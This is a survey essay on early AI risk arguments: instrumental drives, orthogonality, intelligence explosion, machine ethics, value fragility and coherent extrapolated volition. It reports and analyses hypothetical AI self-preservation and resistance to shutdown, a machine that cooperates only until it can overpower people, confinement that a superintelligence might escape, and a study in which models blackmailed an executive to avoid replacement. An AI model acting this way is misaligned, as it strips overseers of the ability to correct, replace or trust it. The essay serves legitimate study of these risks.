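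Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but we would not normally call this a drive.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the Utrecht research group blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. This is correct for ordinary chess programs. Deep Blue could not have resisted being unplugged, because it could only choose chess moves. Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine whose model of the world includes itself, its plug and the people nearby, and whose goal concerns that world. His claim that the argument covered all the systems at the conference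 was therefore too broad, unless he meant much more powerful descendants of them. He was reasoning from theory, since nobody in 2008 had a machine capable enough to test the argument on.

### Almost any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligent machines would not necessarily come to want what good people want. If they naturally did, the drives would matter less. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, and held that nearly every point on it represents a possible mind. A superintelligence could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a very unintelligent system that may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so will not stay intelligent for long.

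Bostrom drew some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If that is true, no amount of learning about right and wrong will change what a machine wants. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a stronger desire might override them, or a machine might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

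Bostrom also used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom was willing to accept that, but pointed out that the man might still be excellent at predicting events and making plans. A machine could likewise lack whatever faculty is needed to appreciate moral reasons and still be very good at achieving its goals.

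This claim is about which minds are possible, and it does not predict which goals a particular project will produce. Bostrom mentioned two better ways to predict those goals: competent designers get the goals they intend, and a digital copy of a human brain may inherit its owner's motives. To argue that dangerous goals were likely and not just possible, the institute needed its premise that good goals are hard to specify. Bostrom argued for this premise only briefly, saying that a machine that values nothing but the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare.

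### The same means for different ends

Bostrom restated Omohundro's drives as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

He qualified each of them more carefully than Omohundro had. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy keeps the goal. An agent may deliberately change its final goals, for example by making promise-keeping one of them so that others will trust it. People do something similar when they decide to have a child they expect to love. Greater intelligence is also not always worth the resources it requires. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of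 its own brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock.

Bostrom hedged less about resource acquisition, at least for a superintelligence with advanced technology and no rivals. Even a modest goal might not limit the resources it acquires. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it is 99.9% sure it has done so. Another inspection might raise its confidence to 99.99%. If it values no other action more, it will inspect again and keep acquiring the equipment to do so.

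Impatience would not necessarily stop an agent from sending probes to gather resources in space. Let B be the benefit of launching one more probe in 100 million years, and C the value of the resources the launch would use. An agent that cares less about the distant future multiplies both by the same small fraction f, so f doesn't affect the decision, apart from a constant adjustment for the probe's travel time. The argument fails if launching probes takes too many resources or if other agents already hold the resources the probes would gather, and Bostrom admitted that nobody yet understood how powerful rivals would change such calculations.

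Bostrom therefore warned that a long record of good conduct would be poor evidence about a machine's final goals. A machine that calculates pi may do best by cooperating with people while they are useful to it or strong enough to stop it. If it later finds that it could calculate more digits by destroying people, its behaviour will change at once.

### Could intelligence bring morality with it?

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman considered three ways in which intelligence might make a machine kind. Kindness might benefit the machine, the machine might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each of these insufficient, or unlikely unless designers deliberately brought it about.

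People benefit from being kind partly because they can watch, reward and punish one another. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reported a talk in which Fox pointed out that people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. According to LessWrong's summary of the paper, benevolence is a useful means for an AGI only while humans have roughly equal power. The summary also discusses how people who are kind for advantage can come to value kindness in itself, a change that Immanuel Kant described. A powerful AGI would probably avoid such a change, because acquiring new final goals makes an agent less likely to achieve its present ones.

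András Kornai took the opposite side in *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014). He thought that no physical lock or other safety device could restrain an AGI, and he wanted a mathematical guarantee instead. He hoped to get one from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive morality from the bare fact of acting for a purpose. Gewirth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
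2. I cannot act at all without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My only ground for the claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Consistency requires me to grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

If Gewirth's argument is valid, a rational AGI that harmed people would contradict itself, whatever its final goal. Kornai wanted only to rule out the worst outcomes and did not say that such an AGI would be helpful. He made his conclusion conditional on a formal proof that the argument works.

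The third step is the doubtful one. A chess robot needs freedom to play chess, so it has reason to keep its freedom, but it can do that without claiming a right to anything. An animal that fights its way out of a trap makes no moral claim either. Even if the step holds, Bostrom could answer that a machine may plan very well while tolerating a contradiction that does not interfere with its plans. Fox and Shulman's point about goals does not settle the matter alone, because Gewirth's agent keeps its purpose and only discovers that the purpose comes with obligations. But Kornai needed a proof to guarantee safety, and he had only a research programme.

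### Must a superintelligence have goals?

Both sides of that dispute assumed an agent that pursues goals, which Müller doubted. He thought a superintelligence might have no individuality or goals, perhaps because it has no desires, conscious experience or body. In his view, the classic critics of AI and more recent work in cognitive science had given reasons to think that AI was unlikely to develop toward full agency. He granted that a superintelligence without goals might still be dangerous, but thought people know even less about that danger.

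Müller's doubt applies to the chess robot, the sand counter and the pi calculator, since only something that pursues an aim would have the drives. An AI that only answers questions might escape the argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon were not very reassured by this, because they thought a question-answering AI had dangers of its own, and that once one team had built it safely, other teams would soon build systems less carefully.

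Economic pressure is a better answer to Müller. Sotala and Yampolskiy described how people hand over decisions to machines because machines are cheaper and faster. In 2000, for example, the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. Automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 before human supervisors had much chance to react. If people want machines that act on their behalf, someone will build agents, whether or not intelligence requires agency. On this account, people could lose control gradually, without an intelligence explosion, as the machines they relied on became harder to replace.

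### From human level to superhuman

Muehlhauser and Salamon admitted that nobody had a reliable method of forecasting when AI would arrive. They used a simple model to show how little the past reveals. Imagine that each year has the same unknown chance p of producing human-level AI. The probability of 56 years without it is (1 − p)⁵⁶:

- if p is 90%, this is 10⁻⁵⁶, which is practically impossible;
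- if p is 10%, it is about 0.3%;
- if p is 1%, it is about 57%.

Decades of failure to build AI are therefore strong evidence against its arriving any moment, but they provide little evidence about whether it will take 200 years or two million.

They then listed things that might slow progress, such as harder discoveries or the collapse of society, and things that might speed it up, such as better algorithms. Deep Blue played chess at world-champion level in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion instructions a second, and six years later Deep Junior did so with a hundredth of that. They concluded that it would be a mistake to be 90% confident either that AI would succeed in the coming century or that it would not.

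They were also impressed by AIXI and by Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Both were poor guides to the general-purpose systems of the 2020s. Their brief remark that the greatest leaps in speech recognition and translation had come from massive datasets was a better guide.

Their reasons for expecting machines to go far beyond human ability were mostly comparisons between software and brains:

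- **Size.** Skulls and metabolism limit the brain, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Humans have about 3.5 times the brain size of chimpanzees.
- **Speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or less, and the brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence.
- **Copying.** A person who goes to college improves only one worker. If one AI gets 10% better at its job, its owners can replace all the others with copies of it.
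- **Editing.** Programmers could change a digital mind far more precisely than surgeons can change a brain.
- **Shared goals.** Nobody can turn a hundredfold pay rise into a hundred times as many working hours. A group of copies with the same goal could do so by renting more computers.

The point about copying is the strongest, because all software can be copied. The point about size is weaker, because brain size in humans has a correlation of only about 0.35 with IQ, which accounts for about an eighth of the variation in IQ. Nobody knows how far such figures carry over to machines.

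An intelligence explosion would add to these advantages. Following Hanson, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that automating AI design would speed it up dramatically only once AI did nearly all the work. If AI did half the work almost instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace, design would go twice as fast. Raising AI's share to 51% would increase the speed-up only to 2.04, but going from 98% to 99% would raise it from 50 to 100, and at 100% the human bottleneck would disappear. Progress could therefore look slow for years and then become very fast. The calculation leaves out steps that better design cannot speed up, such as experiments that take a fixed time or the manufacture of chips.

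It also leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take less than two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten take 1,023 years. Machines are improving themselves in both cases, so the claim that their growth will accelerate needs its own evidence. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) separates the claim that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence from the further claim that their growth will then accelerate rapidly until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

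Muehlhauser and Salamon left open how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated this at length on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, and MIRI reprinted the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single AI could quickly overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many competing groups to share the gains. Some AGI researchers who rejected the institute's conclusion still accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by Loosemore and Goertzel, called Good's vision "quite plausible".

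The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson. Econlib (2016) published a numbered version of Yudkowsky's argument, and Caplan complained in reply that Yudkowsky spoke of possibilities without giving a probability or date. The complaint was reasonable, since a possible event may not be worth planning for. Caplan added that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before that decade ended.

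The idea has lasted longer than the institute's version of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That figure comes from an argument about what such AI could do, not from measurements of how much existing systems have sped up research, so it cannot show which of the two series above is closer to the truth.

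### Safety research first

Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", in which work that reduces risk advances faster than work that increases it. They adapted the idea from Bostrom, who in 2002 proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For AI, this meant solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value before anyone built a superhuman machine. They did not want to give up AI altogether; they thought a safe superintelligence might cure cancer and stabilise economies.

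Muehlhauser and Salamon had little faith in simpler precautions, such as physical confinement or tripwires that shut down a misbehaving AI, because these would pit human intelligence against a greater intelligence. Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a global system that would hold off the singularity while people worked out what they wanted from it. Muehlhauser and Salamon welcomed the idea of extra time, but they suspected that the Nanny's builders would first have to solve nearly all the problems of Friendly AI. They also said that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one.

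Robin Hanson's comment, printed after their chapter, attacked this plan. He thought their worry had little to do with AI. Human power has grown over the long run, the growth has sped up in large jumps from foraging to farming to industry, and values have changed faster whenever power did. Older generations therefore live alongside younger ones who are stronger and want different things. Hanson quoted the chapter's most alarming passage with "descendants" in place of "machines", and it still made sense. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. In his view, Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted total success and were willing to hold back progress until they could be sure of it. He called this "value totalitarianism", by analogy with rulers who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control.

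Hanson doubted that the plan could work. Transparent AI designs would have to come early and perform well, and either every team would have to choose good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. He also distrusted anyone with the power to do that. His objection was serious, and the chapter's remark about a Friendly AI with a lead tends to confirm it. Hanson still counted value totalitarianism among the options.

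In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon briefly answered an earlier version of the objection, which Hanson had made to the philosopher David Chalmers. They argued that some groups of people died out in past conflicts between generations, but this conflict might end the human species. To Hanson, whether the descendants are machines or "biological meat" hardly matters. His comparison works best if the older generation lives out its life among successors whose values it dislikes. Parents have usually survived their children's rise to power, but Muehlhauser and Salamon did not expect people to survive the rise of machines.

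## Why not program a moral theory into the machine?

If almost any goal makes a powerful machine dangerous, the obvious remedy is to give it a moral goal. Philosophers have worked out many moral theories in detail, and by 2010 machine ethics researchers had turned parts of some of them into software. Writers at the Singularity Institute knew this research but thought its approach would fail for an AGI.

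### What machine ethicists had built

Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen surveyed the young field of machine ethics in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents* (Boyles 2018) summarises the designs they described. In a top-down design, programmers write moral principles into the machine. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns right and wrong from experience, as a child does, or programmers develop it by artificial evolution. A hybrid starts with some principles and refines them as it interacts with others. A top-down care robot might have a rule against deceiving patients, while a bottom-up one might learn from people's reactions which lies upset them. A hybrid would start with the rule and learn that a surprise party is an exception.

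Wallach and Allen did not expect full moral agents soon. They rated machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A gun with a childproof safety catch is low on both, and whatever morality it has comes from its designers' forethought. Wallach and Allen hoped engineers would move machines up both scales through small improvements.

One of the few working systems was MedEthEx, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006. It handled a single kind of dilemma. A patient refuses a recommended treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program learned a principle for such cases in four steps:

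1. A person scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.
2. The program subtracted one option's scores from the other's.
3. For a few training cases, the designers supplied the answer that ethicists agreed on.
4. The program searched for a general rule about the differences that fitted all those answers.

A doctor should accept a patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic if it comes from a long-held religious belief, but should try again to persuade him if it comes from an irrational fear of medicines. The program's rule was to challenge a decision if it was less than fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a great benefit. The scoring allowed only 18 possible cases, and from four of them the program found a rule that gave the accepted answer in the other 14.

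The Andersons believed that no ethicist had stated this rule before and that the program had discovered it. But the program could only choose between two options, and a person still had to judge whether the patient was devout or merely frightened, which is most of the difficulty with real patients.

### Assumptions that fail for an AGI

Three visiting fellows of the Singularity Institute took a short paper to a philosophy conference in Tokyo in 2009. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, accepted that machine ethics suited the robots of the near future. They argued that it relied on four assumptions that need not hold for a machine at or above human level:

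- People design the machine, and it cannot alter itself. An AGI that can rewrite its own code needs goals that it will not want to rewrite.
- People are stronger than the machine, so they can use rewards and threats to keep it cooperative. A machine that has outgrown them must want good outcomes for their own sake.
- Engineers can test the machine in surroundings much like those in which it will work. A machine that keeps gaining abilities also keeps entering new situations, where motives that used to produce harmless behaviour may produce a catastrophe.
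- Development goes in small steps, and people check each one. An intelligence explosion could leave no time for the checks.

The point about testing is the strongest of these, because it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Engineers already see ordinary software fail when conditions change.

Shulman and colleagues also used the computer scientist Gary Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines, which follow rules about how to respond to particular stimuli, and choice machines. A choice machine has a utility function and picks whichever action it expects to lead to the best outcome, so it can deal with situations that nobody foresaw. Shulman and colleagues concluded that an AGI should be close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's. This makes any mistake in the values more serious, because a choice machine will competently pursue even slightly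 wrong values, while a rule-following robot may stop when it encounters an unfamiliar situation.

### The literal genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used a thought experiment to consider what would happen if a choice machine adopted a moral theory that philosophers have already written down. An unstoppable genie gives someone fifty years to supply a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. They called it a Golem Genie, after a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows its orders to the letter. The genie is powerful enough to reach its goals by unforeseen methods, and it takes every instruction literally. They expected a superintelligent machine to resemble it in both respects.

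Suppose the principle is to maximise pleasure, as hedonistic utilitarians recommend. The programmers would have to define pleasure, and could look to neuroscience for a definition. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to sensations, not a sensation itself. A machine that maximised this gloss in humans could operate on everyone's brain so that lying motionless on the ground felt as good as anything can. If the definition were broader and counted any reward signal as pleasure, the machine would not need people. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it could.

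The surest way to minimise suffering, which seems a more modest aim, is to kill everyone painlessly. Satisfying desires would let people decide what matters, but their desires conflict. If two players both want to win the same chess match, the machine can satisfy at most one of them unless it rewires both to want only to lie on the floor. Individuals also have inconsistent preferences, which no possible world could satisfy, so changing the person is again easier than changing the world.

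Rules about what the machine may do also have problems. If programmers add a rule from outside the machine's goals, the machine has reason to get around it, just as Omohundro's chess robot would get around a lock on its own code. If they make the rule part of the goals, they have to define words such as "harm" and "human", which raises the same problem as defining "pleasure".

Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected the bottom-up approach of learning ethics from cases. They retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but it illustrates a real problem with learning from cases, because many different rules can fit the same examples. Muehlhauser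 and Helm therefore argued that the design of a machine's goals "must be explicit to be safe".

The cases are persuasive about theories that tell an agent to maximize some quantity, but not all moral theories do this. Muehlhauser and Helm lacked the space to examine virtue ethics, contract theories and W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, and invited readers to test these themselves. Omitting Ross's theory was unfortunate, because MedEthEx was built on duties of this kind. Muehlhauser and Helm also gave few details of a solution. One reader of an early version complained in a LessWrong discussion, *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, that it spent a long time on the problem and then "just ends".

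Mathematical results about populations independently support the claim that no simple moral formula is adequate. World A has a million people, each with a welfare of 100, for a total of 100 million. World B has 200 million people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1, for a total of 200 million. A machine that maximises total welfare chooses B, which most people find repugnant. If it maximises average welfare instead, it chooses A, but it would also choose a world with a single inhabitant whose welfare is 101 over A. Ethicists have proved that every formula of this sort violates some strong intuition. Eckersley went further than Muehlhauser and Helm, who wanted a better utility function. He concluded from such proofs, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, that an AGI should not have a utility function at all.

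### Do people know what they value?

Muehlhauser and Helm used psychology to argue that people don't know what they care about, and so couldn't write that down for the machine if no philosopher's theory was good enough. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the men to explain their choice, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Few of the men noticed. The others happily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and one said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had picked looked solemn.

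Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected do something similar. Researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, and he got up and left. The word had not reached his left hemisphere, which produces speech. When asked why he was leaving, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

The chapter makes the same point about moral judgements, which apparently shift with the smell of fresh bread or with a foul odour too faint to notice. This part of the evidence now looks weak. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments on disgust and found a small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

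Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, provided evidence that human values are complex. Neuroscientists had found neurons in primates whose firing rates track how much the animal expects to value each available action. At least two systems contribute to that value. One repeats whatever brought a reward before, as when someone sets off for the office on a Saturday out of habit, and the other works out the consequences of each action. How much a person values something also depends on their reference point, such as whether they already own it.

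All this is a good reason not to ask a committee to list humanity's values from memory, but it does not show that a machine could never learn them from what people do and write. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves hoped that the deliberate system might contain a hidden, more consistent utility function that researchers could extract. They wanted an AI to act on what people would value after learning more and reflecting, rather than on the inconsistent values people have now.

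### Leaving one value out

Yudkowsky argued that even a nearly complete list of values could be disastrous. Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes his analogy with a telephone number, in which someone who dials nine of his ten digits correctly may not reach a person who is 90% similar to him. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), his paper for the AGI-11 conference, says that people commonly react to the problem of Friendly AI by either proposing a simple design or saying that nobody needs to constrain the machine. He thought the problem was solvable, but not simply, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a starting point for further reflection.

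Yudkowsky had given concrete cases in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. A machine with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feeling of discovery or friendship but not real discoveries or friends, and spend eternity feeling that it had made a breakthrough. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so that no conscious being would enjoy them. He admitted he did not know whether the third case was possible.

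In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the LessWrong thread about the paper, a commenter objected that any efficient agent exhibits something like boredom, because it has to explore options it knows little about. Yudkowsky had already answered in *Value is Fragile* that such an agent explores only as much as is useful. A diner with 10,000 dinners ahead of her might try 100 restaurants and then eat at the best one 9,900 times. Most people would want more variety than that, for its own sake.

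The telephone analogy is weaker than these cases, because the digits of a telephone number are arbitrary, and whether values work like digits is the point in dispute. The effect of leaving out a value depends on how values combine. Suppose a machine has 12 units of effort to divide among friendship, discovery and pleasure, but its designers forgot friendship, so it splits the effort between the other two. If the worth of a life is the product of the three, an even split gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, while the machine's split gives 0 × 6 × 6 = 0. If the worth is their sum, both splits give 12 and the omission makes no difference. Yudkowsky needed only some values to work like factors in a product, and he said that not every omission would be fatal. Consciousness is the most convincing example of such a factor, since pleasure and friendship are worth little if nobody feels anything.

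### Safety engineering instead of ethics

Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed with much of this but wanted to give up on machine ethics. They complained that most papers in the field only argued about which school of ethics to implement, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics. They wanted a machine that was stable and safe by design, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than one that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain conclusions, as people do. They called for a new discipline of "AI safety engineering" to build such machines.

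One of its tools would be confinement. Yampolskiy had treated this as a problem in computer security, in which a sealed machine must not exchange information with the outside world except through channels its keepers allow. The keepers ask only multiple-choice questions that people could answer without the machine's help. For example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test. If exactly one works and she tests them in random order, she will need 4.5 years on average to find it. If the machine correctly recommends which to test first, she saves a year and a half on average. If it recommends the wrong one, finding the cure takes six years instead of three. The machine's answer is also only one bit per cure, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

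Yampolskiy and Fox considered this a stopgap that a superintelligence might defeat. Their lasting solution was a goal system that takes all human values into account and keeps doing so as the machine improves itself. Somebody must still work out what those values are, so the ethical problem remains despite the change of name. The engineering approach did add the habit, mostly missing from machine ethics, of assuming that a system will fail and asking how much damage it could then do.

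Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, published a broader critique in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014). He thought that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computers and the complexity of the world. Even a fast computer cannot always check every possible plan. If a machine has ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. Brundage also argued that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. A hospital's robots could treat every patient impeccably while the hospital turned away people who could not pay.

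Human nurses offer no guarantee of good behaviour either, but hospitals still employ them. The lack of a guarantee is a decisive objection only if a single failure could be irreversible. The Singularity Institute believed that a failure of AGI could be, but few machine ethicists believed this of the robots they studied.

### How machine ethicists answered

Wallach's answer was mostly about priorities. According to Patexia's *Rise of the machines?*, he said that even some of the problems in his own book might be "putting the cart before the horse". The article describes a field with more immediate concerns, such as whether the Geneva Conventions should apply to military robots. Focusing on these concerns was a sensible use of a small field's time in 2009, but it did not address the institute's argument that the theory had to be ready before anyone knew they needed it.

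Steve Torrance, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, raised a different doubt in *Ethics and Consciousness in Artificial Agents* (2008). He described an "organic view", on which moral agency requires a kind of reasoning that depends on empathy, and therefore on the ability to feel. Computers probably cannot feel, so on this view programming could not make them full moral agents. Torrance argued that machine ethicists should take the view seriously, though he did not insist that it was correct. A machine without feelings could still be dangerous, because it could carry out the pleasure-maximiser's plan.

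Boyles defended machine ethics as a protection against the dangers the institute described. He argued that moral reasoning is a central human ability, so a machine with human-level general intelligence should have it too. He therefore wanted philosophers to help decide between top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs, though he acknowledged that there was no consensus on which would work. His argument does not address the institute's main concern, which is that a machine may be able to reason about morality, as a fraudster can, without acting on its conclusions.

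Machine ethics researchers later became more cautious about their aims. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* surveys the arguments on both sides and finds good initial reasons to build ethical machines, but it says that trying to build them creates risks that researchers need to manage.

### Do language models refute the argument?

Large language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and answer most everyday moral questions sensibly, though nobody gave them an explicit definition of pleasure or harm. If values are so hard to specify, it is surprising that a machine could pick up so much of them from text.

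Matthew Barnett put this challenge to MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger should now think alignment is easier than they once had, given how well OpenAI's GPT-4 followed directions and kept within moral limits. He argued that people had needed a way to specify which outcomes were good or bad in terms a machine could use, and that GPT-4 could now do this about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of having believed that AIs would fail to understand human values.

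Yudkowsky replied that the argument had always been about a machine's goals. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his 2007 essay about a device that grants wishes literally. In the essay, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, and the device grants the wish with an explosion that hurls her body out. Yudkowsky wrote in the note that the complexity of human values matters because people would have to get all of it into a superintelligence's own values. He said this complexity does not imply that a superintelligence would be unable to predict or understand human values.

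The early texts mostly support him on this. Bostrom had already distinguished a superintelligence's moral thinking from its motives in 2003. Yampolskiy and Fox considered a machine that could predict people's answers to moral questions, and remarked that tests of this ability measure "prediction power, not motivation to act on moral principles".

Muehlhauser and Helm also thought that training on cases would produce the wrong generalisations and that safe goals had to be explicit. Language models are evidence against this view of learning. Yudkowsky had a similar dispute with Hibbard, who proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky warned that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a machine better than people at recognising happiness would not be fooled by such pictures,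 and Yudkowsky reproduced the reply in *Magical Categories* (2008). Hibbard better predicted what machines could learn to recognise.

However, a learned measure of happiness that works well on ordinary faces may still fail when a machine searches for whatever scores highest on it. Researchers have found images that look like noise to people but that an otherwise accurate image classifier labels with near certainty. The machine may likewise find something that scores highly but is not happiness.

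Asking a model moral questions cannot settle what it wants, so the dispute is about its behaviour. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett granted that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he thought it more plausible that good behaviour generalises well from training, as it does in people. He counted this as significant evidence, though he said it would not make machines cleverer than people easy to align. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that training shapes what a machine does during training but gives little control over what it will want once it is far more capable.

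Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested behaviour directly in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic. They gave sixteen models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several other models did so in most of theirs. Some noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Still, the result shows that a model can recognise that an act is wrong and do it, a possibility Barnett thought less plausible for GPT-4.

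Even people who agree that models answer moral questions well are assuming some standard for a good answer. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that current tests of how ethical an AI system is fail. They would rather speak of values than of ethics, because values always belong to someone, so anyone who tests for them has to say whose they are.

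## Whose values should a general AI follow?

Anyone who wants an AGI to follow people's values rather than a moral theory must decide whose values count. They must also decide whether the machine should act on the wishes people have now or on those they would have if they were better informed, and what it should do when wishes conflict. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Waser each proposed a procedure.

An invented example helps to compare them. A town of 100 adults has a safe cure for ageing. Sixty want to make it compulsory, with a $1,000 fine for refusing. The other forty want no fine. A powerful AGI will carry out whatever its procedure produces.

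### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, began with the difference between what people choose and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky called Fred's underlying wish, which only box B would satisfy, his "volition".

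Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. The machine starts from a model of people's minds and predicts what they would want if four things were true:

- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
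- **They had grown up further together.** People change one another's minds, so the machine has to predict how they would interact as well.

"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and no strong opposition counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Wishes also count for less if the machine cannot predict them well, if they contradict themselves, or if the people concerned would find them hard to understand. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons nobody today can grasp. Yudkowsky thought this might justify protecting today's cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them.

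Suppose that 35 of the town's 60 supporters want the fine only because they falsely believe that untreated people spread disease, and would stop caring if they knew the truth. The other 25 would still mildly favour the fine. Ten of the 40 opponents wrongly think the cure is dangerous and would also stop caring, while the other 30 would still object strongly to forced treatment. That leaves 25 mild supporters against 30 strong opponents, so there is no fine. Yudkowsky discouraged this kind of speculation. On SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, he allowed it only to people who had donated to the Singularity Institute, with each $10 buying 48 hours of argument.

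If extrapolated wishes diverge because humanity has not yet decided what it wants, the machine should leave the options open. If they are too chaotic to predict, it should set the problem aside, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent.

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first program that works out what program humanity would want to run next, and he did not expect it to govern anyone permanently. On SL4, he explained that the collective volition would itself decide about the AI's code. The town might therefore get a constitution with a right to refuse treatment, not just a ruling on one fine.

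Muehlhauser and Helm recommended ideal-preference theories, the broader family that includes CEV. These theories look to what people would want under better conditions. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. They also mention Paul Christiano's sketch of another such theory, in which an AI approximates the values a group would settle on if it had unlimited time and resources to think. Muehlhauser and Helm's recommendation leaves open whose preferences the machine should improve, and how.

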